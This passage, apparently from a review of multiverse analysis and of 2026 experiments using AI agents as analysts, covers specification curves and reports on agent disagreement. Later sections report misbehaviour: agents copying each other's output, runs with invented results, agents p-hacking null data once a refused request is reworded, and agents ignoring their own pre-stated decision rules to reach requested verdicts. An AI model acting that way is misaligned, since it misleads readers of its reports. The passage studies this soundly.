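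The results of the second survey, of 502 women, were less clear. Of its 210 specifications, 42 percent gave a significant result for religiosity, 49 percent for social attitudes and 57 percent for a preference about campaign donations. For social attitudes, the result depended mostly on how Steegen et al. classified women who chose one badly worded answer, "dating or involved with only one partner". It was nearly always significant when they counted these women as single and never significant when they counted them as being in a relationship.

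This finding is useful because the problem can be fixed. A clearer question would have removed the fork and cut the grid from 210 specifications to 70. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before seeing the data, would have stopped the data from influencing the choice, but the researchers would still have had to pick one of three arbitrary groupings.

### Plotting and testing the whole set

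Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed a similar method with a standard picture and a significance test. The analyst starts with every specification that fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another. (Adding 1 to a variable before taking its logarithm and adding 1.1 are duplicates.) The analyst then runs them all, sorts the estimates from lowest to highest, and marks under each one the choices that produced it. The bus study's four specifications look like this:

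| Minutes saved by the new route | −3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the 71-minute trip | | ● | ● | |
| Keep it | ● | | | ● |
| Compare means | ● | ● | | |
| Compare medians | | | ● | ● |

The first column shows that the new route looks slower only if the analyst both keeps the long trip and compares means.

Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on a 2014 claim by Jung and colleagues that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Of the four critical letters that followed, two objected to including storms with more than 100 deaths, one wanted an extra term involving property damage, and one wanted to leave property damage out. Simonsohn and colleagues listed five analytic choices, whose reasonable options combined into 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. It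 had the predicted direction in 1,704 specifications but was statistically significant in only 37. Changing almost any arbitrary choice in the original analysis made its result insignificant, so readers did not have to decide which critic was right.

It is hard to judge whether 37 significant results out of 1,728 is a lot, because the specifications overlap heavily. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore shuffled the names among the storms 500 times, which breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves the rest of the data unchanged. They ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset, and 425 of the 500 produced at least 37 significant results. That gives a p-value of 0.85 for the set as a whole.

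The agreement in direction among nearly all the estimates was weak evidence too, with a p-value of 0.156. Every specification uses nearly the same storms, so a few deadly ones with feminine names can shift almost all the estimates in the same direction.

A result can also hold up across defensible analyses. Simonsohn and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious résumés with distinctively Black names or other names. Résumés with Black names got fewer calls in all 90 specifications, and the difference was significant in 85. The shuffled data almost never produced that many significant results (p < 0.002). The experiment's second finding, that a better résumé helped applicants with Black names less than other applicants, was significant in only 13 specifications, and the evidence for it was mixed.

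### Deciding what belongs in the grid

The number of specifications grows quickly with each added choice. The 1,440 specifications for market efficiency in the futures-trading study came from only seven choices (2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5), and one more yes-or-no choice would double that to 2,880. *IPMAN* (2026), on the visual display of multiverse results, cites a political science analysis by Ganslmeier and Vlandas with 3.6 billion specifications.

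Deciding which specifications are defensible is harder than running them, because an analyst with limited computing power can run a random sample of a few thousand. Simonsohn and colleagues say that "only an expert, not an algorithm" can identify the defensible ones, and that different experts will come up with different sets. Steegen et al. call their own method "inherently subjective".

Treating a choice as arbitrary when one option is clearly better can hide a real effect. If an analyst does this with five yes-or-no choices, the grid has 32 specifications, and only one makes the right choice throughout. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out that the justified part is then 3 percent of the grid, or 0.4 percent with three options per choice. If the justified specification shows an effect and most of the others show none, the median estimate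 will be about zero. Del Giudice and Gangestad call very large analyses of this kind "black holes" because they look exhaustive but hide the real effect.

One of Del Giudice and Gangestad's examples is a 2019 study by Orben and Przybylski of teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One well-being questionnaire had 25 questions, and about 80 percent of the variation in its total score was signal rather than noise. The study also used averages of one to four of the questions, which added more than 15,000 measures. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that only 14 percent of the variation in a single question is signal, rising to 39 percent for an average of four.

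Noise weakens a measure's correlations, which scale with the square root of its signal share. A single question would therefore give a correlation about 40 percent as large as the full questionnaire would, and four questions would give one about 70 percent as large. Most of the short measures used four questions, so they would make an association look smaller but not make a large one disappear.

Orben and Przybylski concluded that any association between technology and well-being was small. Twenge and colleagues then ran their own specification curve analysis on the same datasets and found a substantial negative association for girls who used social media. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, use this dispute to show that running many analyses does not necessarily persuade anyone. Part of the disagreement is about the estimand, since girls' use of social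 media is a narrower subject than teenagers' use of technology.

Mixing estimands can make results look more fragile than they are. Katrin Auspurg, who made a similar criticism of the red-card study, re-examined the 3.6 billion specifications. According to Rohrer and colleagues, she chose a clear estimand and found that many of the models were unjustified, and that those models produced much of the variation.

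Control variables cause the same problem, because adjusting for one can remove bias or add it. In the red-card example, adjusting for a player's position changed the question the analysis answered. Del Giudice and Gangestad note that Simonsohn and colleagues later advised against treating the choice of controls as an ordinary fork, although they had treated it that way in their own hurricane analysis.

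*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examines three well-known multiverse analyses, keeping only the specifications that some stated set of causal assumptions would justify. One result still looked fragile. In another case, a notorious instability came from specifications that no stated assumptions supported. In the third, a result that had looked fragile no longer did. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a wide spread of results may come from the choice of specifications and not from a fragile finding.

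### A multiverse is also a script

Anyone who reruns the hurricane code will get 1,728 estimates, 37 of them significant. Rerunning the code doesn't show whether those were the right estimates to include, so the multiverse has the same weakness as an ordinary replication package.

In the bus study, the share of specifications that favour the new route depends on which ones the analyst includes. In the original grid, the new route is faster in three of four specifications. If the analyst considers only means, it is faster in one of two. If the analyst adds a third way of comparing the routes, the average after removing each route's fastest and slowest trip, it is faster in five of six. All three grids are reproducible and defensible, but the share favouring the new route ranges from 50 to 83 percent.

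Statements such as "the effect held in 83 percent of specifications" can therefore mislead. Rohrer and colleagues report that people tend to treat the most common result as the most likely to be true. But the share depends on how many similar options the analyst listed, and on whether they are all equally good. Gelman co-wrote both this critique and the 2016 article that introduced multiverse analysis. The critique treats the method mainly as a way to question published studies. The method is much less reliable for answering the research question itself.

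Analysts can also choose the list of options to suit a conclusion, or leave an unfavourable multiverse out of the paper. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) proposes asking a group of independent researchers which options to include. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest that researchers preregister the whole set, and argue that it is harder to select a whole family of analyses unnoticed than a single one. Readers can see the list and object to particular items, which is an advantage over an ordinary paper. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) recommends a fair selection of alternatives, with reasons for each, over the largest possible grid.

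### Ten management papers assessed by AI agents

Multiverse analysis takes a lot of work, and AI agents can now do most of it. *When AI Analysts Disagree*, also by Gao and Xiao, first reports a pilot in which 150 agents gave differing answers to the same questions about market data. It then describes a system that produces a multiverse for a published paper. The system divides the work among several agents, none of which checks its own output:

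1. One agent reproduces the paper's main estimate.
2. A second lists every fork it can find and the options at each, without judging them.
3. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and chooses the significance test. It does this before the system has produced any alternative estimates, so it cannot favour the options that give a particular result.
4. A fourth writes and runs the code for the grid, and a fifth checks that code against the list.

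Two more agents compare the findings with what the authors wrote, then draft a report. Before each run, a person checks the file that records the paper's main claim.

Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a leading management journal. The agents listed 1,857 options and rated 281 of them invalid. Running every combination of the remaining options was impossible, so each grid varied only the four to eight forks the rating agent considered most important. The ten grids produced 1,755 estimates at a median cost of $56 a paper. The code checks caught several serious errors, including an invalid procedure that an agent had labelled a randomisation test.

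Gao and Xiao reproduced all ten original estimates, though they had only considered papers whose files made that possible. They then counted how many specifications supported each published conclusion, meaning that the estimate had the published sign and a p-value below 0.05. They first used Anthropic's Claude models, then repeated the whole process with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to see how much the answers depended on the AI model.

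| Paper | Same direction as published | Conclusion survives | Conclusion survives, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 72% | 9% | 30% |
| C | 95% | 3% | 6% |
| D (first outcome) | 99% | 78% | 0% |
| E | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| F (main result) | 100% | 67% | not tested |
| G | 95% | 17% | 6% |
| H | 77% | 0% | 38% |
| I | 64% | 10% | 46% |
| J | 93% | 47% | 0% |

Most papers' estimates kept their direction but lost statistical significance. A low survival rate does not mean a finding is false, because a study with little data can miss the 0.05 threshold in most specifications even when the effect is real. In paper C, the median estimate was about 1.2 times the published one, but only 3 percent of specifications were significant. A high rate is not conclusive either. In paper J, 91 specifications supported the conclusion, but 90 of them also found an "effect" on outcomes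 from before the treatment.

The papers seldom discussed the choices that mattered most, such as which units served as the comparison group or how the data were cleaned. Five papers made a reassuring claim that did not hold in their own data, and three of these claims were that a particular choice made no difference. One paper, for example, reported similar results without a certain group of treated units, but without that group the estimate fell to about zero. When a paper defended a choice, the defence often held up. These ten papers are not a random sample, so five in ten is not an estimate of how common such problems are.

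### Two of the ten papers

Paper E uses a version of difference-in-differences to study a policy that different groups of units adopted at different times. A known flaw in the standard regression for this design is that it uses groups that already have the policy as a comparison for groups that adopt it later. In the burglary example, suppose a policy steadily reduces burglary in City A from year three, and City B adopts the same policy in year six. If the analyst uses City A as the comparison, the continuing decline in burglary there will make the policy in City B look useless or harmful.

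The agents broke down paper E's estimate and found that it came entirely from comparisons of this kind. They removed those comparisons and ran 108 specifications. The effect had the opposite sign to the published one in 78 percent of the specifications, and it was not significant in the published direction in any of them. The 0 percent survival rate therefore depends on the decision to rule out the paper's own method. That decision is well supported, because the flaw is a textbook problem and the second model also found no support for the published conclusion.

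Paper H is less straightforward because its treatment was assigned at random, but to only a few groups. It found a significant effect using a wild cluster bootstrap, a test that corrects for having few groups. The rating agent instead chose a randomisation test, which simulates the random assignment many times and counts how often chance alone gives an estimate as large as the real one. Under that test, the paper's own specification had a p-value of 0.229, and none of the 180 specifications was significant.

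The second model chose the bootstrap, and 38 percent of its specifications supported the conclusion. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, also preferred the bootstrap and rated the randomisation test questionable. The paper's conclusion therefore had either no support or a fair amount, depending on a single rating.

The agents found evidence against paper H that is much stronger than its survival rate and does not depend on this rating. When they reassigned the treatment at random, so that it could have no effect, the paper's method still produced estimates that averaged about four-fifths of the published one. The method was evidently picking up a difference that existed before the treatment. After the agents adjusted for that difference, the estimate fell by about 40 percent and was far from significant.

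### How far to trust the validity ratings

The disagreement about paper H was not unusual. Gao and Xiao matched 334 options that both models had considered, and the models gave the same rating to 66 percent of them. The models agreed more often about statistical technique (74 percent) than about what to measure and whom to include (60 percent). They reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers.

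In three of the other four papers, the models gave different answers about which significance test was appropriate. Paper D had the highest survival rate, 78 percent, but according to the second and third models it had too few treated and untreated units for any of the available tests to be informative. Its 78 percent is therefore as contestable as paper H's zero. All three models gave the same answer on the decisive choice in paper B, where standard econometrics is clear.

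The ratings also influenced results within a single run. For paper A, all 216 specifications were positive, and a test of the whole set gave a p-value of 0.035. The first version of that test had given 0.09, but the agent that checked the code asked for a change because the placebo dates (false start dates for the policy) were too close to the real one. This was a good reason, but the change moved the result across the 0.05 threshold, and a multiverse analysis is supposed to expose choices like this.

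Agreement between models would be only partly reassuring, since they may have learned the same conventions from the same textbooks. Gao and Xiao did not have human econometricians rate the options independently, so nobody knows how often the agents reject a sound analysis or accept a poor one. They say their sample is too small to estimate the rate of false alarms and the assessments are not verdicts. The ratings are most useful as a list of choices for a specialist to examine.

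The disagreement over paper I had a different cause. The first model listed an adjustment for trends that already differed between the groups before the treatment, and the second model did not. The specialist can't examine a choice that isn't listed. Without the adjustment, 46 percent of specifications supported the conclusion, compared with 10 percent with it.

### Forks that fixed lists miss

Some researchers have looked for missing forks by studying what analysts do. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu had AI agents analyse several datasets, including the red-card data, and classified the agents' choices using 21 categories fixed in advance. In one set of 207 analyses, about a third of the 1,120 choices they recovered fitted none of the categories.

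In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) tried to build the list from the analyses themselves. Their system uses language models to read each script and pick out every decision, then groups the decisions into forks. It puts two options at the same fork if one competent analyst couldn't do both in a single script. Keeping and dropping the 71-minute trip are therefore options at one fork, but dropping the trip and comparing medians belong to different forks because an analyst can do both.

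Balaji and colleagues applied this to 204 of the agents' analyses of the red-card data and 19 by the original human teams, and found 317 forks. Their map recovered nearly all of the 11 main decisions that Bertran and colleagues had listed. But 60 percent of the decision points that analysts reached most often had no counterpart on that list, such as searching through specifications outside the script that the agent handed in.

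Between 7 and 9 percent of the decisions appeared in an analyst's code but not in the written report. That figure is uncertain because it roughly doubled in one comparison when a different model did the reading.

The number of forks is uncertain too. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the grouping step on identical input, they got between 281 and 317 forks. The variation was mostly among forks that few analysts reached. A complete second run found all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached in the first. The system also tends to split similar forks in uncertain cases, so 317 is probably too high.

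Few of the decision points mattered much. Only 17 were both contested and common, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them. Together with 19 others, they predicted about 29 percent of the variation in whether an analyst concluded that referees were biased, but only 8 percent of the variation in the size of the estimate. These are correlations, since nobody assigned the choices at random.

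A grid built from just the 17 contested forks, with two options each, would have 131,072 specifications. Balaji and colleagues leave it to people to decide which of those options are defensible.

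## Do AI analysts agree with one another?

Another way to find the forks in an analysis is to give many AI analysts the same data and question, have each work alone, and see where their answers differ. Several research groups did this in 2026, often by repeating a study that human teams had already done. The results matter to anyone who relies on a single run, because a user can keep the run they like when runs disagree, and agreement may come from a habit of the model rather than the data.

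### 150 agents and one fund

Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) and the later *When AI Analysts Disagree* describe the same experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence. A hundred agents ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model and fifty on the costlier Opus 4.6. Each worked in a sealed container because agents in earlier trial runs without containers had found and copied each other's output.

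Gao and Xiao asked whether six features of the market had changed between 2015 and 2024, without suggesting an answer. The experiment, including two rounds of revision, cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, compared with about 27 person-years for the human study it copied.

The table shows the first round. The last column gives the share of the variance in the estimates that a single choice explains.

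| Feature | Median change per year | Interquartile range (percentage points) | Most important choice | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.1% | 2.4 | Signed or absolute measure | 17% |
| Quoted spread | −6.2% | 0.4 | Logarithms or plain values | 88% |
| Realised spread | 4.8% | 5.3 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.8% | 10.7 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
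| Volatility | 3.1% | 0.5 | Logarithms or plain values | 21% |
| Price impact | −10.3% | 10.3 | Which measure of impact | 62% |

For trading volume, 90 agents added up the dollars traded and found growth of about 6 percent a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a fall of nearly 5 percent. All 150 results were statistically significant. Both groups were right about what they measured, because SPY's price rose strongly over the decade and fewer shares changed hands for more money. Gao and Xiao had asked only whether "daily trading volume" changed, without specifying dollars or shares. For the quoted spread, their instructions defined it as the gap between the best selling and buying prices, and the agents almost agreed.

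Some forks are much less visible. Many agents measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, which is how well one price change predicts the next and should be near zero in an efficient market. Agents that tracked the signed autocorrelation found a median change of −0.6 percent a year, while those that tracked its absolute value, which can take just one call to `abs()` in the code, found +1.6 percent. If autocorrelation moves from −0.2 to −0.1, for example, the signed number rises while its absolute value falls.

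Trading volume is the extreme case, with one choice explaining 95 percent of the variance. For three of the six features, no single choice explained even a quarter.

### Feedback and imitation

In the second round, two AI reviewers criticised each report, and the agents revised their work. About 42 percent of the agents changed a measure, but the interquartile range moved by less than 11 percent for every feature. More estimates moved away from the median (36 percent) than towards it (28 percent). Among the human teams, the spread had shrunk by 47 percent over four stages of feedback and revision.

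In the third round, each agent read the five top-rated reports. Of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation, 62 switched to the variance ratio, the efficiency measure in those reports. Where agents converged on one type of measure, the interquartile range within that group fell by 80 to 99 percent.

The agents' switches on the volume question suggest that this convergence was mostly imitation, as Gao and Xiao conclude, rather than learning from good reasons in the top reports. Among agents that had used dollars, 87 percent switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If a good argument had persuaded them, most would have moved in the same direction. The convergence was also partial, since the spread narrowed for some features and widened for others when all measures were pooled.

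### The same prompt, ten times

Gao and Xiao's agents all started from the same instructions, so some of the differences between them came from the randomness in how a language model generates text. Users can reduce that randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable next piece of text, although in practice its output can still vary.

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to combine twelve yearly files of government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, calculate how often each department reappointed people, and test whether that rate was related to the number of appointments. They ran each model with two styles of prompt and four temperatures, which made 48 settings, and repeated each setting ten times. Only 42 of the settings were distinct, because one model ignores temperature.

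Runs with identical settings often produced different estimates, even at temperature zero, and the estimated relationship varied in size and sign. The differences began in data preparation. For instance, the models sorted records differently, which changed the appointment that counted as a person's first. They handled missing department names differently, which changed the sample in the final regression.

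The conclusions varied less than the estimates, and only a few runs found a statistically significant relationship. The test used a single dataset, and unlike Claude Code, the models could not inspect their results and correct themselves. Rerunning a saved script from one of these runs will give the same number every time, but rerunning the prompt may give a different one.

### AI runs and human teams

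Huang and colleagues gave 158 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same futures-trading task and instructions as the 164 teams in the human study. An agreement with the exchange barred them from showing the model the data, so GPT-5.2 wrote its code from a description of the dataset. The researchers' system ran the code and returned any error messages.

The table compares the estimated yearly changes. In each cell, the AI figure comes first and the human figure second.

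| Quantity | Median (%) | Width of the middle half (points) | Width of the middle 80 percent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 / −1.1 | 4.2 / 6.7 | 7.5 / 27.3 |
| Realised spread | −0.2 / 0.0 | 8.4 / 7.5 | 25.7 / 28.4 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.7 / −3.3 | 0.1 / 1.2 | 0.1 / 3.7 |
| Realised spread on clients' trades | −0.8 / 0.1 | 5.9 / 5.9 | 16.2 / 27.1 |
| Share of clients' trades made with market orders | 0.5 / 0.0 | 4.1 / 0.8 | 120.2 / 2.5 |
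| Clients' relative trading revenue | 1.0 / 0.0 | 4.5 / 21.4 | 11.5 / 248.5 |

The middle half of the AI estimates covered a narrower range than the middle half of the human estimates for only three of the six quantities, but the middle 80 percent covered a narrower range for five. The main difference is that the AI runs produced fewer extreme results.

The AI runs agreed more closely than the human teams because they made a smaller range of choices. All 158 runs estimated the change over time by fitting a trend line, which only about 35 percent of the human teams did. Most of the other teams averaged the relative changes from one period to the next. No run removed or capped outliers, whereas about a third of the teams did, and hardly any runs used daily data.

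Some of this narrowness is an improvement. No AI run averaged relative changes in daily data, the biased method behind many of the extreme human estimates. But the lack of outlier treatment may have a worse cause, since an analyst who never sees the data has little reason to suspect outliers.

The AI runs' estimates for clients' market orders varied more than the humans' did. One run in ten reported growth of 120 percent a year or more, which a share of trades could not sustain for long. Huang and colleagues then matched each analysis to the nearest path in a fixed list of common choices and recalculated its estimate. After that, the middle half of the AI estimates were all the same, so the extreme results came from something the list did not cover. One possibility is mistakes in code written without seeing the data.

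Huang and colleagues call the gaps between AI and human results "AI errors", but they do not assume that the humans were right. To check whether weak human analyses explained the gaps, they looked only at the eight teams that scored highest on credentials, reproducibility and peer ratings. Those teams' medians were close to the full sample's, though eight is a small number of teams.

Agents that can see the data may be more varied. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration data to 20 runs of Claude Code and 20 of Codex, with a neutral prompt. For each pair of statistical models, they calculated the share of choices appearing in at least one model that appeared in both. The median was about 0.45 for pairs of human models and for pairs from Claude Code, and 0.70 for pairs from Codex.

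By this measure, Claude Code varied as much as the human teams and Codex varied much less. But the measure compares statistical models, not analysts. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 models per run, compared with 16 per human team, so some of its variation is within single runs.

### Picking the run one likes

In that experiment, 18 of the 20 Claude Code runs found no support for the claim that immigration reduces support for social programmes, and two supported it. Suppose a user wants a report that supports the claim, and each new run has a one-in-ten chance of producing one. Ten runs would then produce at least one supportive report 65 percent of the time. They would cost about $32 at $3.17 each, the median cost of a first-round run in Gao and Xiao's experiment. The user could publish the supportive report with a working script and a neutral prompt.

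A precise question does not remove this danger. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) fixed the estimand in advance for three datasets. The first was the red-card data, and the second came from a trial of AI coding tools, with the hypothesis that the tools slowed programmers down. The third was a US election survey, with the hypothesis that people who watch more TV news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely.

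Four language models made 4,946 runs in total. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results or the wrong estimand. Even among the runs that passed, the estimates for TV news ranged from negative to positive, as the agents still had to construct the variables, choose what to adjust for and decide how to combine survey years. This disagreement is more troubling than the one over trading volume, because defining the quantity did not settle it.

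In the red-card data, Balaji and colleagues attribute about 11 percent of the variation in the agents' verdicts to the choice of how to calculate standard errors, nearly three times as much as to any other analytic choice. Standard errors affect whether an estimate counts as statistically significant, so two runs can report the same effect and reach opposite conclusions.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' *persona*, a short instruction giving an AI analyst a prior belief or role. In the most sceptical persona, they described the hypothesis as implausible, and in the most confirmation-seeking one, they encouraged the agent to search for a supportive analysis. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed between the two by 34 percentage points for TV news and 66 for the coding trial. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

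The auditor rejected more than half of the runs from the two personas that sought confirmation, compared with about 22 percent of the other runs. These rejections narrowed the gap in support but did not close it. The auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts, so it may have accepted weak choices that it would have made itself.

### Agreement from shared habits

Gao and Xiao repeated their first round with 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex. For trading volume, 34 of the 35 counted shares, and the interquartile range fell from 10.7 points to 1.7. With the same data and instructions, only 60 of the 150 Claude agents in the first round had counted shares. A user who saw only the Codex runs would probably conclude that the question had an obvious answer. Methods also differ between models from the same company. All 50 Opus agents measured market efficiency with variance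 ratios, whereas 87 percent of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation.

Codex may count shares 97 percent of the time whether or not that suits the question. If so, the 34 matching choices have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind about whether to count shares. They would be strong evidence for counting shares if each agent had weighed the options independently.

Using AI models from several companies helps. Claude and Codex agents both put the median change in the quoted spread at −6.2 percent a year, which is more reassuring than either figure alone. But AI models from different companies also tend to make similar choices. In the immigration experiment, the median similarity between Claude Code's statistical models and Codex's was 0.55, while their similarity to the human teams' models was 0.38 and 0.45. On the outcome that combined all the social programmes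 into one score, both agents' estimates differed from the human ones in the same direction. Cui and Alexander likewise found that when the six AI models' reappointment rates differed from a human analyst's, they were nearly always lower.

The strongest sign that AI analysts share habits is that all 150 Claude agents and all 158 GPT-5.2 runs used a trend line. Gao and Xiao suspect that their instructions encouraged this by asking for an average yearly change. The wording cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 had the same instructions as the human teams, most of which used another method. The trend line avoids a known bias, which is a good reason to use it regardless of how many runs did.

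Shared habits also complicate using AI analysts to check whether a written method leaves out details that matter, though the approach is promising. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the red-card study and let them fill in whatever it left out. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, which suggests that the missing details did not matter. But the estimates would also cluster if the agents all filled the gaps the same way out of habit. Here, the human team had made its own choices about those details and got a similar answer, which is some independent confirmation.

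## Do AI analysts find what they are asked to find?

A user who dislikes an AI analyst's answer can rerun the agent until it gives one they prefer. Telling the agent what to find at the outset would be easier, and four experiments in 2026 tested whether that works. Their results differ, partly because the researchers made different requests and partly because the models changed between February and November.

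Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, pressed agents for significant results and asked them to manipulate analyses. P-hacking means searching for an analysis that gives a low p-value. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their immigration experiment with prompts that favoured one conclusion. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about the research question. Gunsilius and colleagues gave the same beliefs to newer models, and separately asked agents for a compelling finding in data that contained no effects.

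| Experiment | Date | AI analysts | What they analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asher and colleagues | February 2026 | Claude Code and Codex | Four political science papers with null results |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | June 2026 | Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) | The immigration survey data |
| Miao and colleagues | July 2026 | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6), with a check on Codex (GPT-5.4) | The immigration survey data and three health datasets |
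| Gunsilius and colleagues | November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5; GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol | The immigration survey data, a minimum-wage survey, and data with no effects |

### Pressure and direct requests

Asher and colleagues tested AI agents on published papers that had found no effect. An agent that finds a sizeable effect where the paper found none has probably searched for it. Across 640 sessions, simply pressuring the agents to find something mostly failed, as did directly asking them to manipulate the analysis. But when the researchers reworded the request, the agents produced inflated estimates.

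A search through specifications is the same calculation whatever the user calls it. If an agent refuses the search under one description and runs it under another, its refusals will mostly stop people who ask bluntly. A determined user can reword the request, and others may happen to use the accepted wording without realising that it invites a biased answer.

The experiment used only four papers, and because all four had null results, it can't show how readily an agent would hide a real effect. The agents' resistance to mild pressure is consistent with the modest effect of the milder personas in Bertran and colleagues' study.

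### Estimates and verdicts

Alizadeh and colleagues distinguish two stages of an analysis. The *design layer* consists of the choices that produce the estimates, such as which countries to include and which model to fit. The *verdict layer* is the step from those estimates to a conclusion about the hypothesis.

Suppose an agent tests whether immigration reduces support for six social programmes and finds a significant fall for four of them. The hypothesis counts as supported if the decision rule requires at least four significant negative effects, but not if it requires all six. An analyst who chooses the rule after seeing the estimates can therefore choose the conclusion.

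The experiment had safeguards against this. Each agent had to write a plan before running any analysis, follow it as written, and cover all six programmes. It was also told not to tune its results. At the end, it chose a verdict of support, lack of support, or not testable.

Alizadeh and colleagues ran each agent 20 times with this neutral prompt, 20 times with a biased prompt and 20 times with a confirmatory prompt. The biased prompt opened by telling the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. The confirmatory prompt instead asked the agent to explore other defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

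| Prompt | Claude Code runs supporting the hypothesis | Claude Code estimates significantly negative | Codex runs supporting the hypothesis | Codex estimates significantly negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 18.7% | 3 of 20 | 23.4% |
| Biased | 5 of 20 | No detectable change | 4 of 20 | No detectable change |
| Confirmatory | 18 of 20 | 26.0% | 5 of 20 | 24.7% |

The biased prompt barely changed the estimates. Both agents' average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations of support, which is slightly less favorable to someone who wants a negative effect. The human teams with the toughest views on immigration averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for the teams in the middle. The prompt did seem to change some methods. Claude Code included more countries, and Codex more often adjusted for fixed differences between countries and years. But neither agent consistently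 shifted along the choices that Borjas and Breznau linked to ideology in the human teams, and with 20 runs none of the individual shifts was distinguishable from chance.

The confirmatory prompt reversed Claude Code's verdicts but changed its estimates much less. This is possible because even a neutral run contained results that could support either verdict. Of the 53 or so models in a Claude Code run, roughly ten gave a significant negative effect. The same output can lead to a report that emphasizes those ten or one that weighs them against the rest.

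Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated a rule for reaching a verdict. Under the confirmatory prompt, only eight did, and at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule reached a verdict of support.

Missing rules can't be the main explanation, though. Since 18 runs ended in support, at least six of the eight runs that had stated a rule must have ended in support. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. The agents seem to have written rules and then not followed them. The number of conclusions that quoted the rule from the plan fell from ten to two. One run decided after seeing its results that 16 of 18 effects in the expected direction was enough, and another replaced the test its plan required with a looser count. A rule written in advance gives little protection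 if nobody checks that the conclusion follows it.

Design choices also changed somewhat. Claude Code used clustered standard errors, which allow for the fact that people in one country resemble each other, in 36 percent of models under the neutral prompt and 20 percent under the confirmatory one. Leaving them out usually makes a result look more certain than it is. For Codex, the share of significantly *positive* estimates fell from 15.8 to 5.0 percent. Alizadeh and colleagues see no sign in this that the instruction steered Codex, although the instruction pushed in the direction of fewer positive results. The confidence intervals overlap, so the drop may be due to chance.

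It is fair to say that Claude Code did what the user asked, since the prompt requested supportive results. This becomes a problem when the user passes the report to someone who never sees the prompt. Codex isn't generally safer, either. On the ten impossible tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench, a similar instruction lowered Codex's accuracy but not Claude Code's.

### A belief in one paragraph

A month later, Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief alone could change an AI analyst's estimates. They used four questions on which researchers disagree: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, each a short paragraph stating a view that real researchers hold. Every persona ended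 with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously.

Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, and it could see all earlier results before choosing the next ten. After the last round it picked one of the 100 models as its main finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. With 20 agents for each persona on each question, the four questions took 160 runs and cost about $270 in all. Miao and colleagues kept the 137 runs that passed a review for serious errors.

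On immigration, the agents with the two personas reported effects that differed by 0.020 on average, or 2 percentage points of support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share. The gap between human teams with opposing views was 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72 percent of it. Miao and colleagues grouped the teams differently from Borjas and Breznau, whose raw gap was slightly larger. On the other three questions, the results also differed by persona. For example, agents that believed social media harms teenagers reported larger effects than sceptical ones.

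The agents differed far more than the humans in statistical significance. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction count as significant. The average z-statistics of the opposing human teams differed by 0.6. Miao and colleagues report a difference of 5.7 for the agents, although Gunsilius and colleagues read 4.2 from a chart in the same paper. Both figures are at least seven times the human difference.

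Part of the gap could have come from a real pattern in the data that one side noticed and the other missed. To test this, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which removes any link between immigration and attitudes. The personas still disagreed by 0.008. Because the shuffled data contained no real pattern to notice, that disagreement came entirely from the agents' choices. The gap on the real data was two and a half times as large, perhaps because the real measures of immigration produce systematically different results.

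### Exploration, then selection

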